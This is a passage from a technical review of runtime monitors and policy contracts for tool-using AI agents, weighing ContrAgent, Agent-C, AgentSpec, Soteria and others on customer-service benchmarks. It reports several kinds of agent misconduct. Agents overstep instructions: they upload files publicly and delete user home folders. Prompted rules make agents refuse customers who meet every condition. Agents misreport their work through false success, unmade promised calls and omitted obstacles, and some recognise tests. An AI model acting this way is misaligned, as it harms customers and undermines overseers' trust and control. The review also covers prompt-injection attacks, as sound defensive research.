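GPT-5's actions broke the policy in 9% of retail runs and 16% of airline runs. These rates are far below the headline figures for corrupt success but still much too high for an agent that pays out money. Mistral-Large-3 completed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but complied with the policy much less often, so a shop that chose between them by completed tasks would have picked the less compliant model.

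Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94–95% of them. Forbidden actions made up 24% to 35% of the errors in these cases, depending on the model. Misstatements about the policy or the customer's data, which a monitor of tool calls can't catch, made up a larger share for Kimi and Mistral. The manual check covered only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs along with the other models'.

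After the customer confirmed, GPT-5 also sometimes promised to act but never made the tool call. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies a related problem, false success, in which the agent reports a better result than it achieved. A run can't be both a false success and a corrupt success, because a corrupt success reaches the right result. For refunds, a monitor can catch the missing call as an unmet obligation if the shop records the customer's confirmation and requires a refund call to follow it.

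### Differences between models

The widest comparison comes from SOPBench, a benchmark that gives agents written procedures in seven customer-service domains, such as banking and healthcare, and includes tasks that the procedure forbids. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded runs from 23 models and counted the unsafe ones in their sample:

| Model | Unsafe runs in the sample |
|---|---|
| o1 | 3 |
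| GPT-5 | 14 |
| o4-mini | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with thinking | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 | 179 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 240 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 417 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 420 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more capable models commit fewer violations. Models that reason at length before acting also tend to do well, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fewer unsafe runs with thinking switched on. But more reasoning doesn't always help, since o4-mini had about twice as many unsafe runs at high effort.

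These are counts, not rates, so a difference as small as the one between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini isn't meaningful. A model can also avoid unsafe runs by refusing too much. An agent that never issued a refund would have a perfect record in this table but would be no use to the shop.

All of these models are old by now, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Their successors may do much better, but the detailed scores for following a written procedure only cover models up to 2025. The newest measurements are mainly about scope and harmful actions, so comparing GPT-5's 9% with GPT-6 Astra's 0% doesn't show progress on the same problem.

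### Two failures outside the benchmarks

OpenAI has disclosed that its agents broke an explicit instruction, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays reporting by Axios. Several agents working together had been told to use only local files, but they uploaded a workbook to a public hosting service so that others in the group could retrieve it. A model focused on the task would probably do this because it made the collaboration easier. A network rule that blocked all outside hosts would have prevented the upload whatever the model's reasons.

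The other case was an accident rather than defiance. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases. The users had given the model full access without a sandbox. It tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home folder's location, to a temporary folder, but accidentally deleted the whole home folder instead. OpenAI described this as an honest mistake and promised extra safeguards.

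The model apparently failed to predict that its action would delete those files, so better obedience wouldn't have saved them. Likewise, an instruction to ask before any destructive action works only if the model identifies the action as destructive. An approval gate on deletions outside the project folder works without the model identifying them, provided the gate can detect what the command will do.

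According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system card had already documented that GPT-5.6 could look for alternatives and carry out destructive actions instead of asking the user. Prompts that told the model to be especially persistent made this worse. Developers write such prompts because an agent that gives up at the first error is annoying. But telling a refund agent to "keep going until the customer's problem is solved" encourages it to make the third refund attempt.

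When a conversation gets too long, an agent may summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. In another incident from the same disclosure, 27 summaries written by an unreleased model of the Astra family contained instructions that resembled an attack on the model itself, including directions to ignore the developer's messages, according to Asianet Newsable. If the refund rules were only in the developer's message, a model that followed those directions would disregard them. A monitor stores its rules outside the conversation, so the summaries have no effect on them.

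These cases show that models from 2026 still broke clear instructions and made destructive mistakes, at least in some settings. OpenAI chose them for disclosure because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

### The newest models

Progress from one model to the next hasn't been steady. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of the results. OpenAI observed regressions in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially in agent work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For the refund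 agent, this could mean that the monitor blocks a payment and the customer never hears about it. The shop should therefore send refund notices from the payment record instead of letting the agent decide what to report.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than at work, its scores overstate how well it will keep the shop's rules. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the level of challenge to rise over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, since recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but this recognition does make a high score weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

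OpenAI still relies partly on developers' prompts to control when a model checks in with the user. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. It is hard to train a model to ask the right amount for every customer. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra, which it designed to ask more questions, may stop when the user expected it to carry on. For its own models, OpenAI combines training with sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

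Instead of relying on these scores, a shop can measure its own agent by running the monitor on real sessions and logging what it would have blocked, with blocking off for rules that are harmless to break and on for refunds. This gives a count for each rule under the shop's own policy, from sessions with no particular sign of being a test. For rules that need judgement, a tool like AgentPex costs about two cents per run, according to Sharma and colleagues, but it takes more than two minutes and its verdicts need spot checks. The shop should repeat the count whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the reasoning effort.

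## What do experiments with outside enforcement show?

A monitor that blocks tool calls, rather than only logging violations, can prevent a wrong refund, but it can also keep an honest customer from getting her money. Experiments on enforcement therefore have to measure how often the agent finishes its work as well as how often it breaks a rule. The ContrAgent, Agent-C and AgentSpec papers report detailed results, mostly with models from 2025. Two studies from October and November 2026 add results for newer models.

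### Contracts, prompts and a second model

Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 40 tasks in each of SOPBench's seven domains. Each task has a small database, a set of constraints and a label showing whether the procedure permits the user's request. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action doesn't happen. The figures are averages over the seven domains and three trials.

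| Set-up | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none (the task takes 1.96 s) |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Nobody had told the model the rules in the first row, so the 32% there doesn't show disobedience. In the hotel domain, it completed every task, permitted or forbidden. With the rules in its prompt, it avoided 98% of the forbidden hotel tasks but finished only 30% of the permitted ones. With contracts, it avoided every forbidden task and finished every permitted one.

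The contract set-up also left the rules out of the prompt, so the agent learned about a rule only when the monitor blocked a call. Xiao and colleagues didn't test contracts and prompted rules together, the combination most developers would probably use. Adding a monitor to the prompted agent wouldn't have recovered its lost success, because a monitor can't help when the model needlessly refuses a customer without proposing a call.

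The contracts did worse in two domains than in the others. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent gave up after reading a refusal, even though it was free to try again. In the university domain, safety reached only 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's scoring, which can't distinguish a permitted change by the agent from the forbidden one.

### Longer policies and weaker models

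The advantage over prompting depends heavily on how many constraints a task has.

| Number of constraints | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no rules | 93% | 82% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Success, rules in the prompt | 87% | 62% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| Success, contracts | 78% | 77% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
| Safety, rules in the prompt | 100% | 98% | 83% | 90% | 84% |
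| Safety, contracts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

With the rules in the prompt, the success rate fell from 87% to 18% as the policy grew. The model without rules completed all the permitted tasks in the last column, so the tasks weren't getting harder. A model given many conditions seems to start refusing customers who meet all of them.

With one or two constraints, the prompt had a higher success rate than the contracts (87% against 78%), and both had perfect safety. The refund agent has only three rules, so its shop shouldn't expect the large gains at the other end of the table. The case for a monitor there depends more on how much a rare mistake would cost.

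Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety with prompted rules fell from 94% to 45%, while safety with contracts stayed at 98%. But success with contracts fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking a weak model's wrong actions doesn't help it find the right ones.

A monitor may help newer models less. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) used two domains of the same benchmark, under its other name, AgentOrca, to test a monitor that also suggests the next step. A task counted as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. In the bank domain, the monitor raised Qwen3's pass rate from 37% to 80%, but the newer Qwen3.6's only from 82% to 90%. In healthcare, Qwen3 rose from 23% to 92% and Qwen3.6 from 87% to 92%.

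### When the contracts and the score share a source

ContrAgent's 98% safety is less impressive than it looks, because Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the same machine-readable procedures that the benchmark uses to determine which tasks are forbidden. The result shows that the compiler and the monitor work, but not that a team writing contracts from an ordinary policy manual would get 98%.

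A replay in the same paper gives a lower figure. Xiao and colleagues ran the contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models and caught 75.1%. The rate was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, at 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. Misread traces explain almost none of the misses, since correcting the most influential predicate raised the overall rate only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the other misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

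The paper doesn't explain the gap between 54.7% in the replay and 98% live. Possibly the recorded agents had received written procedures and so avoided the obvious violations, which would leave a larger share of the kinds that the contracts cover badly. False alarms were rare in the replay, affecting less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models and 4.5% at worst.

Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, which maintains the open-source runtime that ContrAgent grew out of. The company benefits if contracts look better than prompts, but that is no reason to dismiss the results, and the code is public.

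### Agent-C on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks per domain, in which a simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as the details of someone else's order.

With Agent-C, every model reached 100% conformance and 0% harm. Both results follow from the method, because the study scores conformance against the same rules that Agent-C enforces and counts a run as harmful only if it breaks the policy and achieves the forbidden goal. The informative figures are the scores without Agent-C and the change in utility (the share of ordinary tasks completed without a violation).

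| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Harm without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 11.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The paper's abstract gives Sonnet's conformance without Agent-C as 77.4%. That number matches an average over all 199 tasks, including the 34 adversarial ones, so Sonnet's conformance with ordinary retail customers was higher.

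Sonnet's 29.4% harm rate in retail represents five of 17 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 55%. Even 10% would be alarming for an agent that pays out money, although both models are from 2025.

Blocking violations did little to help customers in the airline runs. Without Agent-C, Sonnet broke a rule in 30% of them. Agent-C prevented all those violations, but utility rose by only 1.5 points, less than one task in 50. In most of the runs where Agent-C blocked a violation, the agent apparently didn't find a permitted way to finish. Some requests may have had no permitted solution.

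The open models gained much more. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, which include AgentSpec and DynaGuard, the guard that uses a second model as a judge:

| Qwen3-32B | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
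| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

In the airline domain, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C, even though a fifth of AgentSpec's runs broke a rule. The difference amounts to between one and two tasks out of 50, and another set of tasks could easily reverse it. Qwen3-8B, a quarter of the size, reached 39.3% with Agent-C on the same tasks, so gaps this small probably don't mean much. The retail gap of 16 points is much harder to explain as chance.

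AgentSpec also checks its rules with ordinary code, so its conformance score of 79% means that the rules written for it missed part of what the scoring covered. Kamath and colleagues wrote those rules themselves, and they report that their set-up failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. They also configured every violation to reject the call, without using AgentSpec's other responses. Someone who knew AgentSpec better might have closed part of the gap.

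### How a refusal can help the agent finish

Blocking calls can even raise the number of finished tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes this to how these benchmarks grade an agent, by comparing the final database with the correct one. If a forbidden change goes through, the agent may be unable to undo it and so fails the task. If a gate blocks the change, the data stay intact and the agent can still take the right step. The gates in that study are small Python tests on a call's arguments and the database.

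The same can happen in the shop, where even a perfect agent can't get the money back once `issue_refund` has paid the wrong card. An earlier gate adds little, though, if the tool already refuses calls that the policy forbids, for example through checks on the payment server.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, measured the effect of a monitor more directly. In their system, the model first writes a plan for the task, a program checks the plan against the rules, and a monitor then checks each call. They ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench with and without the monitor:

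| Model | Completed, plan only | Completed without a violation, plan only | Completed without a violation, plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 38% | 62% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the monitor removed every violation without reducing the number of finished tasks. The agent had a checked plan to return to after each refusal, which may be why it recovered so well. Anand and colleagues report that agents under guards without such guidance often kept repeating the blocked call.

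### AgentSpec's own tests

Wang and colleagues evaluated AgentSpec with hand-written rules in three very different domains, and the evidence is uneven.

The code experiment used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online or opening a hidden connection for an attacker. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The abstract gives a figure of over 90%. This would be consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent ran code that didn't contain the bug it had been asked to write, since the rules would then have flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through things like timing.

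The researchers played the user and inspected each flagged program. They judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the test can't show how often the rules would interrupt normal programming.

The test with a robot agent is better in this respect because it includes safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out 79% of the instructions likely to break or drop something and 69% of those likely to damage property. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

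One rule, which stops the robot from pouring a liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, accounts for 96 of the 250 hazards. This works well in a benchmark with a limited set of objects, but in a real kitchen the robot would refuse to pour water into any container that nobody had listed.

For self-driving cars, the rules prevented the violation in all eight scenarios, which included running a red light and driving too fast in fog. Both the rules and the scenarios came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing driving behaviour. The result shows that AgentSpec can express known repairs, but it is little evidence of how AgentSpec would do in situations that nobody has repaired yet.

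### AgentSpec in other teams' tests

He and colleagues also compared no enforcement, AgentSpec and Soteria on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed without a violation, with conformance in brackets.

| Model and domain | No enforcement | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% (64.0%) | 50.0% (84.0%) | 60.0% (100%) |
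| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20.2% (86.0%) | 19.3% (85.1%) | 35.1% (100%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 30.0% (58.0%) | 26.0% (62.0%) | 70.0% (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% (82.0%) | 56.0% (86.0%) | 88.0% (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 46.5% (87.7%) | 37.7% (88.6%) | 90.4% (100%) |

AgentSpec clearly helped GPT-5.4-mini with airline tasks and made little difference or did harm elsewhere. Anand and colleagues found something similar with Gemma 4, an open model. On a set of business procedures, Gemma passed all five runs on 51% of tasks without a guard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with the researchers' own monitor. On retail tasks the figures were 16%, 19% and 40%. In both studies, the team that set up AgentSpec had also built the system that beat it.

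Most of Soteria's gain for Opus 4.6, from 46.5% to 90.4%, must come from its plans rather than from blocking violations. Without enforcement, only about 12% of the retail runs contained a violation, so blocking could account for at most about 12 percentage points of the gain. Soteria builds its plans from checked sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations, so the model receives a worked-out procedure along with the rules.

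Enforcement also reduced the number of tasks completed in He and colleagues' third benchmark, Toolathlon, which consists of long tasks with files and documents. Without enforcement, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the 43 tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how important the rules are. One of them requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and many users would rather have a finished document, even if the agent didn't reread it.

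The 100% in the last column follows from the method, as it does for Agent-C. He and colleagues also corrected some of their rules while checking the results.

### Running costs

Checking a call against an automaton or a residual formula takes almost no time. ContrAgent's median was about 0.1 milliseconds per call on SOPBench, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, and 0.6 milliseconds on τ²-bench. AgentSpec took 2.8 milliseconds to evaluate its predicates for the code agent, which takes 25 seconds per task, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot agent, which takes 10 seconds.

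The time per task rises by much more than this. ContrAgent added a median of 135 milliseconds to a SOPBench task, which would be enough for more than a thousand checks. Most of that is probably the model reading refusals and proposing other calls. Kamath and colleagues' timings for Qwen3-32B, averaged over ordinary retail and airline tasks, suggest the same:

| Set-up | Time per task | Peak graphics memory |
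|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 333 s | 67.7 GB |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 67.7 GB |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 69.7 GB |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 81.4 GB |

AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, but its tasks took 76 seconds longer, so the agent must have spent nearly all the extra time on additional steps. Agent-C added 147 seconds, which means a customer would wait 44% longer. That time includes solving, regenerating calls and longer conversations, and the study doesn't separate them. On the adversarial tasks, which are short, the time rose from 28 to 50 seconds.

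Planning costs more than monitoring. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.32 without enforcement, $0.34 with AgentSpec and $0.80 with Soteria, which writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where a task needs only one plan, Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Attacks on recorded runs

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent against prompt injection with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Their contracts treat a value as untrusted if it came from a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. The contracts block a call with outside effects if its target is untrusted and isn't one of the legitimate targets for the task.

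Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one harmless task fewer than before. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which has a model select the necessary tools in advance, allowed only 6.8% of attacks on GPT-4o, and the agent completed just as many harmless tasks. However, the filter takes about 500 milliseconds, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent.

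Xiao and colleagues also report 0.8% for contracts learned from recorded attacks, but they tested those contracts on the same attacks, so the figure doesn't measure performance against new ones. The ordinary contracts also had help, because their lists of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task, which a shop wouldn't have for a new customer's request.

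Like the Policy-First Tooling experiment, this test replays recorded runs, so the agent can't react to a refusal. If a hidden instruction makes the agent email a file to an attacker and the monitor blocks the email, Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. After the refusal, a live agent might have ignored the hidden instruction and finished the task, which would make the true completion rate higher than the measured one. It might also have sent the file through another tool, which would make the true attack success rate higher.

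Recordings may also lack the facts a monitor needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* discusses STAC, a benchmark of multi-call attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time because each call looks harmless on its own. Catching them requires reliable records of where each value came from, so the paper treats better recording as a prerequisite for rules that depend on history.

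### What a monitor of tool calls can't see

Of the AgentDojo attacks that the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. If a refund agent tells a customer that damaged goods are never refundable, she may close the chat and lose her money without the agent calling any tool.

ContrAgent showed the same limit on R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. Its contracts flagged 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of the runs they flagged were unsafe. According to Xiao and colleagues, the missed runs were unsafe because of what the text meant, which no check on the calls could establish. Anand and colleagues call their own monitor unsuitable for agents that have to talk with people, because it can't ensure that what the agents write is correct.

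The remaining 18% of the missed attacks used legitimate values in the wrong place. Suppose a customer has two orders that qualify for a refund, and a hidden note leads the agent to refund the one she wants to keep. The order exists and belongs to her, and the policy check succeeds. The shop could require the order number to appear in her own message, but then the agent couldn't help a customer who writes only "the blue jacket, please". ContrAgent's test for untrusted values has a related gap. It compares text, so it can miss an attacker's address if the model rewrites it in another form.

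Finally, the monitor depends on the framework to report what happened. Xiao and colleagues state that ContrAgent's counters rely on these reports being accurate and that protecting them is out of scope. If the framework crashes after sending a refund but before recording it, the counter stays at one when it should be two, and the monitor will allow another attempt.

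## Who writes the contract, and how are its errors found?

A monitor enforces the rules it is given, even if they are wrong, and can't supply a condition that the author left out. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat getting the policy right as a separate job for its author. Most companies start from a manual written for people. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reviews earlier research that found it laborious, expensive and error-prone to turn such documents into rules by hand, partly because the documents are ambiguous.

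### One sentence of a refund policy

Suppose the shop's manual contains the sentence "Damaged items can be refunded within 30 days." An employee would apply it without much thought, but a programmer has to make at least five decisions to turn it into code.

| What the sentence leaves open | A tempting choice | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When do the 30 days start? | on the order date | blocks too much: after a three-week delivery, the customer has nine days left |
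| What must happen within 30 days? | the refund call | blocks too much: a customer who complains on day 29 loses her refund if the manager approves it on day 31 |
| Who decides that the item is damaged? | the model, in the call's `reason` argument | blocks too little: the model can write "damaged" for anything |
| How much may the agent refund? | up to the order total | blocks too little: a broken $20 mug can lead to a $180 refund |
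| What about undamaged items? | refuse them all | blocks too much if another page allows refunds for late deliveries |

A more careful version might look like this:

```
issue_refund(order, item, amount) requires
    damage_report(order, item) == "accepted"
    and reported_on(order, item) - delivered_on(order, item) <= 30 days
    and refunded(order, item) + amount <= price_paid(order, item)
```

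This rule needs a record of damage reports that the model can't write to, which the shop may have to build first. The rule also applies to every refund, so the author still has to add late deliveries and any other permitted reasons as alternatives to a damage report.

Some policy sentences are much easier to turn into code. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car assistant that must close every window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the program reads those positions and derives two obligations, to close the driver's window and the front passenger's window. This rule is easy to translate because it already states the trigger, the threshold and the action.

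The way a single policy clause is interpreted can greatly change the measured violation rate. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an agent without enforcement broke the airline policy of τ²-bench. Of the agent's calls that changed data, 66.3% broke the policy under a strict reading of the clause on customer confirmation, and 36.8% did under a more permissive reading that accepts confirmation for a batch of changes.

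### Rules written by a language model

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into formal statements that a program can check. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), language models have made this translation practical to automate. The published results are encouraging, but the examples show why someone should still read the generated rules.

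Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write AgentSpec rules. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for two of the three domains, a tenth of the test cases as examples. The generated rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. They also prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules had prevented violations in all eight.

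For the robot agent, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were hazardous, and recall the share of hazardous actions that the rules blocked. But the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is normally the recall, so it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4% of the hazards or 29%.

Given the vague guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another rule failed to treat a kettle filled with wine as unsafe to heat. In the code domain, some rules protected only the files that appeared in the examples. For driving, o1's rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the following distance smoothly.

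Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write specifications for Agent-C. On the ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.11% utility with these specifications, the same as with the hand-written ones. The comparison covered only one benchmark and one small model, and it didn't include the adversarial tasks.

Kamath and colleagues print a hand-written and a machine-written rule for `get_user_details`, which opens a customer's profile, and call both correct. The hand-written rule requires the agent to look up the customer first and open only that customer's profile. The machine-written rule also requires a successful lookup but accepts any user ID, so an agent that has looked up Ana could open Ben's profile. The benchmark would probably not reveal this, because ordinary customers rarely ask for someone else's profile.

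The machine-written version also contains six extra conditions, each requiring the agent to open a profile before it uses a certain tool, such as the one for cancelling an order. These conditions look thorough but block almost nothing, because Sonnet joined them with "or". Each one holds automatically if the agent never uses its tool, so the group fails only if the agent misuses all six tools in one session.

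Yu and colleagues counted such defects using their compiler, NOMOS, which has an open 26-billion-parameter model extract candidate rules from a policy and then checks them with ordinary code. The code repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones because they could not work as written. From "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent checked a flight's status.

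A larger, frontier model made fewer mistakes of this kind, but six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that their tool doesn't have. After the checks, the small model's rules reduced violations among data-changing calls from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. They did not perform significantly worse than 16 hand-written rules, though Yu and colleagues note that the sample is too small to show that the two sets are equally good.

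It also matters what text the model translates. Progent's automatic mode writes a policy for each user request, while NOMOS compiles the company's policy once. Yu and colleagues ran both on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and 0% with NOMOS. In most of the attacks that got past Progent, the user had asked for something like "pay the bill, like last month". That request doesn't name an account, so a policy based on it can't restrict the payment to the right one. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee whose account number appeared only in the bill. (Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, and they could test only Progent's automatic mode.)

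### Fixed predicates and human review

ContrAgent gives the model less freedom. Xiao and colleagues divide the translation into three steps:

1. A language model drafts the formula with placeholders. "Check the policy before refunding" might become `(¬A U B) ∨ G ¬A`.
2. Ordinary code replaces each placeholder with a predicate from a fixed list. `A` becomes "the agent calls `issue_refund`" and `B` becomes "the agent calls `check_policy`".
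3. The system translates the finished formula back into prose, and a person compares that with the original policy.

The fixed list prevents the model from inventing a test that the monitor can't perform. The third step lets someone who can't read temporal logic look for mistakes. If the prose reads "no refund until the agent has called the policy check", a manager may object that calling the check isn't enough, because it also has to permit the refund.

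Translating a formula back into English can also hide an error. The faulty formula `¬A U B` fails every session without a policy check, but its translation could easily be the correct-sounding "no refunds before a policy check". Reviewers should therefore also see a few short traces with their verdicts, including one in which nobody asks for a refund. Xiao and colleagues used libraries that a model helped write and people inspected, and they leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

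Palumbo and colleagues add a coverage check that looks for at least one formal rule for each relevant requirement in the original text. This finds requirements the translation omitted, but not ones it got wrong. They point out that when a check fails, the original policy may be at fault rather than the translation.

### What a proof adds

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy as a Python function, along with formal conditions the function must meet. The model first lists the ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible readings. The model then writes tests and repairs the function until it passes them.

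Finally, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

`{C_pre} p {C_post}`

The verifier tries to prove that if condition `C_pre` holds when function `p` starts, then `C_post` holds when it finishes. A proof covers every input that meets `C_pre`, while a test covers only one. Suppose `C_post` requires the function to refuse any unapproved refund above $100, but the code compares the amount with 1,000. The proof fails, and the verifier can return a counterexample, such as an unapproved refund of $500, for the model to use in its next repair.

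If the model mistakenly writes 1,000 in both the code and the condition, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person checking that the conditions match what the user wanted. Their system also uses a language model at run time to extract the function's arguments from the agent's data, so a proven function can still receive the wrong amount.

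On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to 0%, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A second model that judged compliance directly also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added the proof step, so the benchmark can't show how much the proof contributes.

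### Can the rules hold, and do they ever apply?

Some contract errors can be detected before the agent runs. ContrAgent calls a contract consistent if some behaviour could satisfy it, and compatible if its assumption about the environment could ever be true. It needs both tests because a contract whose assumption can never be true requires nothing of the agent, so any behaviour satisfies it and the contract counts as consistent.

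A rule can pass both tests and still be useless. The NOMOS rule that blocked every tool is logically satisfiable, since an agent that makes no tool calls never breaks it. To find this error, the checker must check whether the agent can ever reach each tool. The opposite error is a rule that never applies. If an author writes `issue_refunds` instead of `issue_refund`, every session satisfies the rule because no such call ever occurs. NOMOS finds this kind of mistake without a logic solver by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments.

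Conflicts between rules are harder to notice, especially when different teams write them. Suppose the shop's library contains these four:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| R1, from marketing: email every customer a summary | `F summary` |
| R2, from security: no summary until the address has been verified | `(¬summary U verify) ∨ G ¬summary` |
| R3, from the privacy team: the agent must not verify addresses | `G ¬verify` |
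| R4, from finance: at most two refund attempts | `G(Cnt(refund) ≤ 2)` |

R1 requires a summary at some point, so the second half of R2 is false. The first half must then be true, which requires the agent to verify the address. R3 forbids that, so no session can satisfy all three.

The agent can satisfy any two of the three rules. Without R3, it verifies the address and sends the summary. Without R2, it sends the summary to an unverified address. Without R1, it sends nothing. A checker that compares the rules only in pairs would therefore miss the conflict.

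A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of rules that can't all hold together, but removing any one of them lets the rest hold. Here ContrAgent would report R1, R2 and R3 and leave out R4, which isn't part of the conflict. In a library of 60 contracts, this narrows the search to three. The core doesn't determine which team should change its rule. If it contains only one rule, that rule contradicts itself.

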